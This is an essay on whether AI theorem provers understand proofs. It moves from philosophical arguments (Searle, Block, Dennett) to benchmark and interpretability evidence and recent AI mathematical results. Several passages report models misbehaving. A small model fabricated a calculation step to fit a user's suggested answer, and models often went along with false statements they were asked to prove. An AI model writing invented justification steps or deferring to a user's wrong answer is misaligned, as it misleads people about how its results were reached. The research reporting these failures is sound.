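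### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that success is not enough concerns reference. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a closed room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which Searle doesn't know. The rulebook tells him which characters to send back, going only by their shapes, and it is so good that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's. The argument runs roughly as follows:

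1. Searle in the room does everything that a computer running a Chinese-speaking program does.
2. Searle does not understand Chinese.
3. If running the program were enough for understanding Chinese, Searle would understand it.
4. So running the program is not enough.

Searle's conclusion would stand even if the program worked so well that nobody could ever tell the room's answers from a Chinese speaker's.

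Defenders of the systems reply reject line 3. They argue that Searle is only one part of the room, doing the work of a computer's processor, and that the whole system of person, rulebook and notes might understand Chinese even though the person doesn't. They compare him to a single neuron, which nobody expects to understand English. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what any of the characters meant.

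Defenders of the systems reply can argue that memorising the rules would put a second system inside Searle's head, and that he would have no more access to its understanding than he has to the workings of his own brain. This sounds far-fetched, but so does memorising a rulebook for the whole of Chinese. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, says Searle's argument commits a common fallacy, in which people imagine a person doing the job of one part of a computer and assume that the computer knows exactly what that person would know. The criticism seems right, and it shows that Searle's ignorance proves little about the system, but it gives no reason to think that the system understands anything.

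The Chinese room is also less troubling for some mathematics than for Chinese. Suppose someone worked through Otter's proof about groups by hand without knowing what P meant. That person would miss what the theorem says because they wouldn't know how the symbols relate to other mathematics, such as which familiar structures obey the axioms and where the theorem is useful. In the Chinese case, the missing knowledge is a link between a word and a thing in the world, such as between the Chinese word for "rice" and rice. A program might acquire the mathematical kind of knowledge by working with more symbols. Searle would reply that more symbols are still only symbols, and neither side has done much to persuade the other on that point since 1980.

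### Block's stored table

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* argues against the view that intelligence is only a capacity for sensible behaviour. People had drawn this view from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else.

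A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagines a team of programmers who list all those in which one side always replies sensibly, perhaps by deciding what his Aunt Bertha would say. They store the list in a machine. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation beginning with that sentence and prints the next line. When the judge types another, the machine looks for a conversation that begins with everything said so far. The argument needs three premises:

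1. If the capacity to reply sensibly to anything were enough for intelligence, whatever had that capacity would be intelligent.
2. The machine has the capacity.
3. The machine is not intelligent, because all it does is look things up.

Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". So the capacity isn't enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

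People already judge performances in this way, he argues. Suppose that Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both. His trick is to copy each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so that they are really playing each other. Nobody who found this out would go on thinking that the games showed Jones to be a genius. (Block heard from a colleague that the story is true.)

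Block thinks the table is unintelligent because its processing is too simple, not because its answers belong to the programmers. The second explanation might apply to every program, but Block rejects it because the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers. He thinks an intelligent system needs some kind of "richness", perhaps general principles of learning and problem solving, but admits that he can't say much more about what this is.

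In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, reveals its lack of intelligence, so the example supports a form of behaviourism. Block himself discusses an obvious weakness in the machine's behaviour, which is that its stored conversations contain no information about events after the programmers finished. He replies that a castaway with no news for 25 years is still intelligent. He also extends the table to a robot by storing a response to every possible sequence of sights and sounds. If that robot is possible, it is hard to see what behaviour could reveal its lack of intelligence, and Ben-Yami's objection would then apply only to the machine that types. Missing recent events is hardly a weakness in a table of proofs, because a proof doesn't go out of date.

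McDermott's criticism begins with the size of the table. He limits the judge to 500 characters per remark, mostly in common words, and still counts about 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks at each turn. The volume of the observable universe, measured in the smallest units that physicists find meaningful, is only about 10¹⁸⁵. For fifty exchanges, McDermott puts the table at about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries. (Multiplying out his figures gives 10¹⁸³⁵⁰, but the table wouldn't fit in the universe either way.) Block answers complaints about size by saying that his opponents were making a claim about the concept of intelligence, so the table only has to be logically possible.

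McDermott accepts that and asks where the table could come from. Suppose a computer program modelled Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to talk as she does and, leaving conscious experience aside, had whatever intelligence she has. Programmers often use automatic tools to speed up a program by "unrolling" its loops, which means writing out repeated instructions one after another. Since the conversation lasts only an hour, such a tool could in principle unroll the whole model into Block's table, a gigantic series of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this, answer that". Each change preserves the program's behaviour, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which the intelligence would be lost. He concludes that nobody can simply dismiss the possibility that the table is intelligent.

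This argument is ingenious but probably doesn't show that the table thinks. Thinking could disappear without there being a sharp point at which it is lost, just as a person can go bald gradually. Also, to replace "work out a reply to this remark" with a finished reply, the tool has to work out the reply, so it must in effect run the model on every possible conversation beforehand. McDermott himself disqualifies a table written by actors because it would merely play back their thinking after a delay. The unrolled table seems to play back the model's thinking in the same way, so its reply would be evidence that something had once thought about the question, but not that anything was thinking about it now.

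McDermott mentions in passing a table that would put mathematicians out of work. A user types in a conjecture, and the table prints a proof or a counterexample. If printing takes more than an hour, the user types the conjecture again followed by "Hour 2", and the printing continues. Such a table could settle every provable or disprovable conjecture that anybody cares about. Looking up an answer would require no plan and no understanding of why the answer was right.

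Block's argument therefore succeeds against anyone who *defines* intelligence as perfect performance, but it does much less to show that performance is poor evidence of intelligence. No actual prover has room to store replies to every possible question, so one that solves many new problems must be doing something other than looking up answers.

### A program that lists every proof

A program that fits on a few pages and needs almost no storage can search for a proof by trying every possibility. Formal proofs are finite lists written in a finite alphabet, so the program can generate every possible list in order, starting with the shortest. It checks each one with a procedure like Lean's kernel, discards the failures, and stops when it finds a valid proof of the target theorem. Newell, Shaw and Simon, who wrote the Logic Theorist, called this kind of procedure the British Museum algorithm,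 after the joke about monkeys at typewriters reproducing all the books in the museum.

If a theorem has a proof in the chosen formal system, the program will eventually find it, so it can prove anything a mathematician working in that system could. Checking steps is the only thing it does that resembles understanding. It has no plan, since it tries the lists of steps in the same order whatever the theorem is, and it treats a beautiful proof the same way as nonsense of the same length. So in principle, proving theorems requires no understanding beyond the ability to check proofs.

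The proof-listing program is in one way a better example than Block's table. Nobody has stored any answers in it, and its programmer may never have heard of the theorem, so one can't explain away its success by saying that somebody else had already found the proof.

Exhaustive search is slow. If there are ten possible choices at each step and the shortest proof has 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences of choices, and trying them all at a billion a second would take up to about 3,200 years. Each additional step multiplies the time by ten, so trying every sequence of 30 steps would take more than two thousand times the age of the universe. Both numbers are low for research problems, since a real prover can usually choose among far more than ten ways to combine statements at each step, and research proofs are much longer than 30 formal steps.

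### Whether avoiding search takes understanding

Many people in artificial intelligence concluded that intelligence makes up the difference. Newell and Simon wrote that its task is to "avert the ever-present threat of the exponential explosion of search". The example above shows such an explosion, since each extra step multiplies the work by ten. At a conference in 1978, the philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a version of this view as an objection to Block. He suggested that intelligence may be the capacity to respond sensibly *without* an explosive search, in which case neither the table nor the proof-listing program would be intelligent.

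Block replied that this already concedes his main point, since it makes intelligence depend on how a system gets its results. He also thought the condition was either too weak or too strong. It is too weak if a system only has to postpone the explosion long enough to finish the task, because some version of the table might pass. It is too strong if a system has to avoid explosive methods altogether, because people might fail, since human thinking may also work only on problems short enough for it. The objection that the condition is too strong seems the better one. For mathematics, the sensible reading is that a prover must keep the search manageable on problems people find hard, which is a matter of degree.

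If guidance could narrow the ten choices at each step to the two best, without losing the right one, a 20-step proof would take at most 2²⁰ trials, or about a million. The search would fall from 3,200 years to about a thousandth of a second. Even so, a 100-step proof with two choices per step would take far longer than the age of the universe. Finding intermediate results, or lemmas, solves this problem by dividing the proof into shorter ones. Five lemmas of 20 steps each would take about five million trials in all, or about five thousandths of a second.

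But somebody or something has to pick the two best choices and the five lemmas. Choosing lemmas is very close to what Hamami and Morris mean by having a plan, which is some reason to think that a system can't find long proofs without at least part of what they call understanding. Avigad similarly says that in mathematics in general, the options at each stage are overwhelming, and people use understanding to manage them and work towards their goals.

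Otter's rule for discarding redundant clauses shortens a search in the same way whether the problem is about groups, geometry or who owns the zebra in a logic puzzle. Fearnley-Sander shows how far such general methods could go in the 1990s. Art Quaife had used Otter to prove that the diagonals of a rectangle bisect each other, in a proof that used 23 earlier results and took 555 seconds. If the corners A, B, C and D are treated as points that can be added and subtracted, the proof takes one line. The sides AB and DC are equal and parallel, so B − A = C − D. Rearranging gives A + C = B + D, and halving both sides shows that the diagonals have the same midpoint. This argument also covers every parallelogram, which the Otter proof did not.

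A program by Shang-Ching Chou, based on an algorithm of the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsun, used the algebraic approach to prove hundreds of theorems of Euclidean geometry with no lemmas from the user. Running it, Chou found that many long-accepted results were subtly wrong. Fearnley-Sander says that Otter lacks understanding, but he is less sure about Chou's program and suggests that "it understands enough to prove the theorems". He reasons that its algorithm has deep mathematical content, whereas Otter uses the same method for every subject.

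The understanding here was arguably Wu's. A pocket calculator also multiplies large numbers without search, and nobody thinks it understands multiplication. It applies a method that someone else discovered. So avoiding search can't be enough for intelligence either. It is much stronger evidence of intelligence when nobody has given the system a method for the problem.

Language-model provers are the interesting case because no programmer wrote down which lemmas to try. Avigad remarks that purely symbolic search gets lost too quickly, while language models are good at suggesting promising directions even when they get the details wrong. He cites an early experiment in which training on ordinary internet text made a model better at writing formal proofs. That result would be surprising if formal proof were only a matter of applying rules to symbols.

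A sceptic can say that such a model has only learned statistical patterns in which steps tend to follow which, and that it can guess a good lemma without grasping why the lemma matters. It is unclear how much this objection disputes. On Avigad's view, a system would understand the lemma if it could reliably find it in unfamiliar problems, adapt it when the problem changed and explain what would go wrong without it. The sceptic thinks that understanding is something further, which normally produces these abilities in people but might be absent in a machine that has them.

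### Competence without comprehension

Markus Pantsar is the harshest critic of the older programs. In *Theorem proving in artificial neural networks* (2024), Pantsar says that rule-based provers are "not intelligent in any way", since their processing concerns neither what the theorem is about nor how the proof establishes it. Given a set of axioms, such a prover could list a million theorems, of which mathematicians would find only a few interesting. Pantsar deliberately leaves "intelligent" undefined, which makes such a sweeping judgement hard to assess. It fits the proof-listing program and probably Otter, but it fits Chou's program less well, because the fixed rules that program follows are about geometry.

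Pantsar expected more of neural networks. He thought they might learn for themselves which theorems are worth proving, though at the time he placed this "in the realm of science fiction". So he can't be cited as claiming that *no* prover is intelligent. He also points out that mathematicians accept one another's proofs without knowing what went on in the author's brain. This is a good reason to accept a machine's proof, but not to think the machine understands it.

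Garrido-Merchán and Blanco call a system computationally intelligent if it can learn from data to solve a task efficiently and accurately, and they argue that this requires no understanding. In their view, however complicated the system is, it follows a finite series of computational steps, and those steps are enough to explain what it does without supposing that it has a mind. They agree with Searle about the Chinese room and deny that current machines are intelligent in the psychological sense, which would require an inner mental state.

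This is a reasonable argument against assuming that machines are conscious, but if it ruled out other kinds of understanding in machines, it would rule them out in people too. A neuroscientist might explain everything that a mathematician writes on a blackboard by tracing signals between neurons. This wouldn't show that the mathematician had no plan, because the neurons would be carrying out the plan. In the same way, a list of a prover's computational steps doesn't settle whether those steps amount to a plan. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco acknowledge that their notion of understanding is demanding, and they say that a weaker one would need no reference to subjective mental states. The weaker notion is more useful for explaining how a person or a machine finds a proof.

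Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, describes AI in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023) as separating the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent in doing so. Elsewhere he attributes such successes partly to people reshaping the environment to suit the machine. A dishwasher, for example, doesn't need to scrub dishes as a person would, because engineers designed a box in which hot water and a timer are enough.

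The idea of a box accounts very well for Lean's kernel, which checks proofs using only the shapes of the symbols, but it accounts less well for how proofs are discovered. Putting a problem into Lean removes the risk of error by making answers easy to check, but it leaves the number of possible proofs as large as ever. The prover still has to search through them, whereas the dishwasher's box removes the hard part of washing up.

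Dennett argues in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) that competence usually comes before comprehension. Termites build elaborate mounds without any idea of a mound, and Turing showed that a machine can do perfect arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. People in these debates tend to assume that comprehension comes first and produces competence, as when a student grasps fractions and can then do the exercises. Dennett thinks comprehension is built out of competences rather than added to them, so it comes in degrees.

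On this view, provers can understand to different degrees and in different respects. The proof-listing program would understand almost nothing, Chou's program would understand a little about geometry, and a system that could choose its own lemmas, explain them and reuse them elsewhere would understand a good deal more. Someone who identifies understanding with the experience of insight will object that no set of competences amounts to an experience. Dennett denied that experience was anything beyond such competences, and many philosophers think he was wrong. But the objection concerns consciousness, and a further argument is needed to show that a mathematician's intelligence lies in the experience rather than in what the mathematician can do.

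If understanding is a matter of degree, one can examine a system for it. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, recalls that Turing compared his test to an oral examination, which people use to discover whether a candidate really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". After seeing a proof, a good examiner drops one of the assumptions and asks which step now fails, or asks whether the same idea would work for sums of three squares. (It wouldn't, because 3 and 5 are both sums of three squares but their product, 15, is not.) Otter could not take such an examination, since it accepts problems only as logical formulas and can't answer questions about its proofs. A language model can, though it may answer wrongly.

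## Evidence on what AI provers understand

Researchers have tested whether provers understand proofs in the same ways an examiner might test a student, by changing the problem, planting a mistake, asking for an explanation, and seeing whether the prover can use the idea elsewhere. They can also examine a prover's internal workings to check whether it worked in the way its explanation describes.

Most of the systems tested in the studies below are weaker than the ones that produced the results of autumn 2026, so newer models may not share their failures.

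### Altered problems

Someone who understands a theorem should still be able to prove it when it is worded differently. Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues tested this on 488 Lean problems in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026). They rewrote each problem in 5 to 15 ways, for instance by rearranging the algebra, and used Lean to verify that each version was equivalent to the original.

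Three small open provers did worse on the rewrites. The best of them, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, had eight attempts at each problem. It solved 78% of the originals and 71% of randomly chosen rewrites in one half of the collection, and 62% and 60% in the other half. Developers use the first half to choose between versions of a model, so the larger drop there suggests that the prover had partly adapted to how those problems were written.

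Results on individual problems varied much more. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 failed all 64 attempts at some problems as originally stated, but solved a rewritten version in all 16 attempts. A simple remedy is to spread the attempts over several versions of the problem. With 64 attempts, this raised the score on the second half to 69%, slightly above the 67% for the original wording. So the prover could often prove a theorem but failed because of how it was worded.

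Small changes to the mathematics reduced performance more. *Ineq-Comp* (2025) altered inequality problems in simple ways that come naturally to people. When Olejniczak and colleagues ran DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on this test, it solved 65% of the original inequalities within 32 attempts, but 35% of the altered ones.

General-purpose models show a similar pattern. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested 18 models on problems from the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. Changing the names in a problem lowered scores by a few points at most, even when the new names were misleading. Changing the substance lowered scores much more. OpenAI's o3 fell from 51.5% to 38.6%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 78.4% to 63.5%. The two kinds of drop also had different internal signatures, so they probably don't come from a single weakness.

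Those models were from 2025, and newer ones may lose less. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) instead makes problems harder to read without changing the mathematics. It disguises the text and gives the model instructions for decoding it.

Passing a test like this is only weak evidence of understanding, because changing the names makes almost no difference to Otter either, since P was only a letter with three slots. A more informative test is to restate a problem so that recognising it requires some theory. In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) had experts do this for 30 problems. One original problem asks for a proof that the weighted averages of three points fill a certain triangle, and the restated version asks for a proof that this triangle is the smallest convex set containing the points. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its members.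 Goedel-Prover-V2, the best prover in the study, solved six of the problems only in their original form and none only in the restated form. For GPT-5.4 the counts were two and one, which are too small to support a conclusion.

### Planted errors

A fair test of error-finding must include correct solutions that look odd, because a grader that rejected everything unfamiliar would catch every mistake. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) therefore includes valid solutions with unnecessary steps, such as squaring both sides of an equation and then checking the results. The model must identify the first invalid step or report that there is none.

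Another method is to insert a false line into a correct solution and let the model continue. In an example from *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), nine groups of four people add up to 15 people instead of 36. A model that goes on calculating with 15 has missed the error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses almost the same method to test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer, with 21,238 altered continuations of 7,691 correct solutions. In that test, a model that silently reaches the right answer despite the false line is suspect, because its written steps may not have affected the answer. How much they affect it depends on the difficulty of the task, according to the paper's title. A model does well on both tests only if it stops and corrects the false line.

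Models can also fail to notice that a statement they are asked to prove is false. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) turned about 500 contest problems into plausible false statements and asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best model tested, went along with the false statement 29% of the time. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so current models may do better.

Evidence from outside such tests is mixed. In 2026 AI agents were very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel, yet three of OpenAI's October papers contained a sign error. Yuan and colleagues noticed that general models could often explain what a strange piece of Lean code meant and still be wrong about whether Lean would accept it. This matters little when Lean checks the proof, but it means that a model can produce a proof without being able to judge it reliably.

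### Explaining a proof

By 2013, a classical prover could explain its proofs in passable prose. *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (Ganesalingam and Gowers, 2013) describes a program that solves easy problems, mostly about distances and open sets. The program had a list of moves in order of priority, with the safest near the top, and it made the first one that applied. For example, splitting "x is in A and in B" into two facts is safe, while replacing a concept with its definition is riskier because it can close off a shorter argument. To write up a proof, the program used a sentence template for each type of move and then removed repetition.

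One of its theorems is about an injection, a function f that never sends two different elements to the same value. The theorem says that if x is in both f(A) and f(B), then x = f(u) for some u in both A and B. The program proves this by taking y in A and z in B with x = f(y) and x = f(z). Since f is an injection, y and z are the same, so y is in both sets. The write-up ends with "setting u = y, we are done".

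Ganesalingam and Gowers posted proofs of five theorems on Gowers's blog. Each theorem had three proofs in random order, one by their program, one by an undergraduate and one by a PhD student. They asked readers to comment and to award points for clarity and style, without mentioning a computer, and nobody suspected that one was involved. In a second post, they revealed that a program had written one proof in each group and invited readers to vote on which. Each theorem drew at least 300 votes. Roughly half of the voters picked the right proof, compared with a third expected from guessing, and slightly under half of those said they were certain. Many readers had noticed that exactly one proof in every group ended with "we are done".

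The experiment shows that the program's prose was not obviously written by a machine, but it doesn't show that the program understood the proofs. Readers in the first round had no reason to suspect that a machine was involved, and it is unclear how many of the voters were mathematicians.

The way the program produced its prose is better evidence. Ganesalingam and Gowers argue that simple templates worked only because the program's moves matched the steps of a human reasoner. Each sentence translated something the program had done, so the explanation was bound to be accurate. In Hamami and Morris's sense, the program arguably had a plan, though a shallow one that its makers had mostly determined by setting the order of moves. It was also prone to irrelevant deductions. When proving that the intersection of two subgroups is a subgroup, it could start deducing facts about inverses that a student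 would see were unnecessary.

Language models write much better prose, so their prose is weaker evidence of understanding. Moradifam (2026) warns in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* that correct work with a fluent explanation can look just like understanding even when nobody has done the reasoning behind it. The warning is about students who hand in a machine's solution, but the same worry could apply to the machine. The usual way to check a student's understanding is to ask further questions.

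Yuan and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about which theorem or idea a proof needs. GPT-5.4 got 83% of them right, although it could prove only 10.6% of the problems in Lean. Goedel-Prover-SFT, an open model trained for Lean, also proved 10.6%, but it got only 21% of the questions right, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Part of the gap may be because training on Lean damaged Goedel-Prover-SFT's ability to answer questions in words.

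Giving the models the answers as hints made the difference clearer. Two general models from DeepSeek then proved more problems, while two specialised Goedel provers proved fewer. Doing worse after being told which theorem to use suggests a weak grasp of the mathematics. GPT-5.4's poor score in Lean was partly due to a lack of tools. When it ran as an agent that could search the library and respond to Lean's error messages, it proved 21 problems that it had failed without these tools, mostly with short proofs.

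### Calculation and self-report

A language model's explanation may not match how it got the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, and another computed its last digit, 5, from 6 + 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got this, it described the school method of adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens. It had presumably learned to explain addition from human explanations and learned to do addition separately.

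In another case, the model had to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, and the user had suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated the value, but the tracing showed that it had worked backwards from the user's 4.

People misreport their reasoning too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to attach a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually made a cord swing, and they typically found the solution within a minute. When asked how they had thought of it, most didn't mention the cord Maier had swung, and one, a psychologist, reported an image of monkeys swinging through trees.

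Maier's subjects understood why a swinging cord solved the problem and were wrong only about where the idea had come from. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 seems to be a similar mistake, and it is stronger evidence of poor self-knowledge than of a poor grasp of addition. The cosine case is worse because the written steps were supposed to justify the answer, and Claude made up one of them to fit it, which would be cheating in a mathematician's proof.

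Claude 3.5 Haiku was a small model from 2024, and newer models may describe their own calculations more accurately. But even a good explanation is much better evidence of what a model can explain than of how it found the result.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points, among n points in the plane, can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture about this question.

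Erdős used a rescaled square grid. Since 65 is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4², every point well inside a large grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these distances into 1. Multiplying 65 by 17, which is also a sum of two squares, doubles the 16 to 32, but the distance gets longer, so the grid has to be larger before this gives more pairs. The number of pairs at distance 1 therefore grows only slightly faster than the number of points, n. It is at least n^(1 + c/log log n) for some constant c, and c/log log n shrinks towards 0 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better.

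The model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + ε) pairs, where ε stays the same however large n gets. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a shorter version of the proof, in which ε can be about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Any fixed ε above 0, however small, refutes the conjecture. *Beyond the Library* (2026) formalises the argument in 14,831 lines of Lean, assuming two older results without proving them.

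The proof treats points in the plane as complex numbers, so Erdős's grid consists of the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. If u is a number of size 1, then x and x + u are one unit apart, so the aim is to find a set with many pairs that differ by such a number. Erdős used more and more primes in a fixed number system, while the model kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems. In these systems, one ordinary prime breaks up into many factors, which give more numbers of size 1. Larger systems also have drawbacks that could cancel the gain, but number theorists already knew how to build an endless sequence of systems that keeps those drawbacks under control.

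Nine mathematicians commented on the result in Alon and colleagues' paper. Gowers would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". Arul Shankar concluded that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas". Thomas Bloom was a little less impressed, since in hindsight the construction is a natural generalisation of Erdős's grid. He put the success down to extreme patience and a vast knowledge of techniques. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the same group of experts could have found the counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's, but nobody had a reason to bring them together.

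Such comments are easier to make afterwards. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample himself and thought of using larger and larger number systems, but he found this "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Will Sawin explains that the approach looked unpromising because the natural calculation with any one fixed system just reproduces Erdős's bound, so nothing suggests that the choice of system matters.

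Gowers tried to judge how deep the idea was by asking how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct the proof. One hint would be to look for a counterexample, which is more helpful than it sounds because nearly everyone believed the conjecture. Another, which he got from Sawin, would be to try number systems of increasing size. He guessed that the list would be fairly short, and shorter than the list for the best human work on a related problem about distances. But he also bet that AI would soon solve problems that are harder to explain away. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came six months later.

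These judgements are about the idea in the proof, and a system can print an idea without understanding it. The program that lists every formal proof would eventually print this one. The model's reasoning is better evidence. Alon and colleagues quote a passage in which the model writes that the solution might need number systems of enormous degree, and suggests that this is "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". Shankar reports that the model ran quickly through a vast range of ideas but worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. A system that only recombined familiar steps would have had no reason to slow down there. The model seems to have recognised that the idea was promising, which the proof-listing program can't do. The reservation from the addition example also applies here, and Gowers wonders how much further thinking lies behind each written step.

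The finished argument was also more complicated than necessary. The model used many primes and a delicate balance between two quantities, and Sawin saw after reading it that one prime was enough. That suggests an imperfect grasp of why the proof works, though human first proofs are often clumsy too. Wood complains that the model's paper didn't properly cite closely related earlier work. She also points out that the success doesn't show how often AI's claimed proofs have been wrong.

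It would be better evidence of understanding if the model could explain where the idea stops working, so a good examiner would ask it to. Sawin explained this for the related problem of how few distinct distances n points can have. In that problem, each prime improves the count by a factor only slightly above 1, which is too little to offset the losses.

After OpenAI's result, researchers ran another AI system, *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), on the same problem without internet access. The system, which uses many agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, carried partial results and failed attempts forward over 15 rounds and produced a 22-page draft with the same central construction. The discovery was therefore probably not a fluke of one run, although the people who chose the problem already knew that a counterexample existed.

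### Four kinds of understanding

Classical provers show no knowledge of what their symbols refer to. Large language models can at least relate mathematical terms to one another. GPT-5.4 did this when it picked the right theorem from a list, and OpenAI's model did it when it turned a question about distances into one about number systems. These tests could not satisfy Searle, who wanted a link between symbols and the world.

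Classical programs are still better than language models at following a proof step by step. They make no invalid steps as long as their code is correct, whereas language models overlook mistakes and sometimes "prove" false statements.

There is moderately good evidence that the largest language models understand why a theorem holds, and it comes more from the unit distance result than from the benchmarks. There is almost no such evidence for classical provers, apart from the shallow plans of the 2013 program. In these tests, the small language models trained for Lean look more like Otter than like GPT-5.4. They find proofs, but they can fail when a problem is reworded, and a hint that should help can make them perform worse.

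None of this evidence shows whether AI provers experience insight. OpenAI's model wrote that number fields "deserve a closer look", as a mathematician with a promising idea might. It learned to write from people who experience insight, so it might well write this without experiencing insight itself.

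## Knowing what a theorem is for

The first line of the argument against provers requires knowing what the work is for, as well as understanding why a theorem holds. A reader could follow every step of the unit distance disproof and still not know why anyone wanted to settle the question. Whether a prover knows what a theorem is for depends on what counts as a use, because a number theorist and a pacemaker manufacturer want different things from a theorem.

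### Four kinds of use

A theorem may help prove other theorems, explain or organise a part of mathematics, have a practical application, or benefit a particular person. It can have some of these uses without the others.

The most admired result in OpenAI's October release has many mathematical uses but almost no practical ones. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes occur. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane, with real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that their real parts are all 1/2. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a thin, narrowing sliver of the strip. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, and by symmetry none has a real part below 1/8. The number of primes below x therefore differs from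 the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). For the approximately 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes below 10⁸⁰, the prediction can be off by about 10⁷⁰, or one part in fifty million.

Four other papers in the release already cite this "quasi-Riemann" result, but Leech and colleagues rate its practicality as "none". The closest thing to an application is testing whether a large number is prime, which encryption software often has to do. The software tries a series of test values, any of which may reveal that the number is composite. The new theorem guarantees that if the number is composite, some value on a fairly short list will reveal it, so trying the whole list gives certainty. But this is slower than trying twenty random values, which is already reliable enough. Each random value misses a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so the chance that all twenty miss it is less than one in a trillion.

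The theorems that classical provers prove for industry, by contrast, are useful in practice but not for proving other theorems. The applied mathematician Cook had imagined that such programs would search for theorems of wide interest, but found that their biggest uses were in checking that computer chips and compilers behave correctly. A theorem that a certain pacemaker avoids certain errors, for example, is very valuable to the manufacturer and its customers, but nobody will ever cite it to prove something unrelated to pacemakers.

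One can test whether a system represents a theorem's use by changing the use, keeping the statement the same, and checking whether the system behaves differently. Otter would behave the same. If its theorem about groups had been part of a safety check on a pacemaker, Lusk and McCune would have typed in the same twenty clauses and got the same run. So classical provers have had most of their practical success without representing practical use at all, and they don't represent a theorem's value as an explanation or its benefit to anyone either.

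Provers come closest to knowing what a theorem is for when its purpose is to help prove later theorems. Otter's output records which facts were useful in a proof. A simple program could do the same for a whole library by counting how often later proofs rely on each theorem. This would be a limited notion of use, and the most used theorem would probably be something like a + 0 = a.

A language model does adapt a proof to its use. If a user asks for the same proof for a textbook, for Mathlib and for a safety engineer, it will write three different versions. It can also explain how primes are used in online shopping, or which theorems would follow from a conjecture. A sceptic may reply, with some justification, that an encyclopaedia contains all this too. A model that used such knowledge to decide what to do next would be better evidence that it knows what a theorem is for. Representing how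 a theorem would benefit someone is also not the same as wanting that benefit.

### Hardy's useless mathematics

Before asking how much provers know about the uses of theorems, we should ask how much an intelligent person has to know about them. The number theorist G. H. Hardy wrote with some pride in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940) that "I have never done anything 'useful'". In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published a method of encryption that depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and number theory became one of the more practical parts of mathematics. If intelligence required knowing the practical use of one's work, Hardy and most other pure mathematicians would have lacked it. It would be odd to say that this later application made the number theorists of Hardy's day intelligent.

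Park (2026), in *The Wandering Must Continue*, goes further, arguing that pure mathematics is strong *because* practical use is not its aim. A mathematician who proves a theorem about primes isn't trying to break encryption, and Park thinks that funding only useful problems would produce shallower mathematics. That is hard to test, and some deep mathematics did start from practical problems, such as Joseph Fourier's work on the flow of heat. But the case against the premise requires only the obvious part of Park's view, that people can do excellent mathematics with no application in mind.

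In the talk *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described a group of young technicians who ran calculating machines for the atomic bomb project. At first the army did not tell them what the calculations were for, and they finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them, they finished nine in three months, inventing better methods and working through the night without supervision. Feynman had just taken over the group, so the change of manager may explain part of the improvement. Knowing the purpose still apparently helped a great deal, but the technicians were clearly intelligent before they knew it.

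A defender of the premise can answer that Hardy did know what his theorems were for, though not in the practical sense. Hardy thought a theorem's seriousness lay in "the significance of the mathematical ideas which it connects". One example he gave of a fact without such significance is that 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers that are multiples of their reversals (8712 = 4 × 2178 and 9801 = 9 × 1089). He thought this suitable for a puzzle column. Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes is no harder to state, but it concerns the primes, on which a large part of arithmetic rests.

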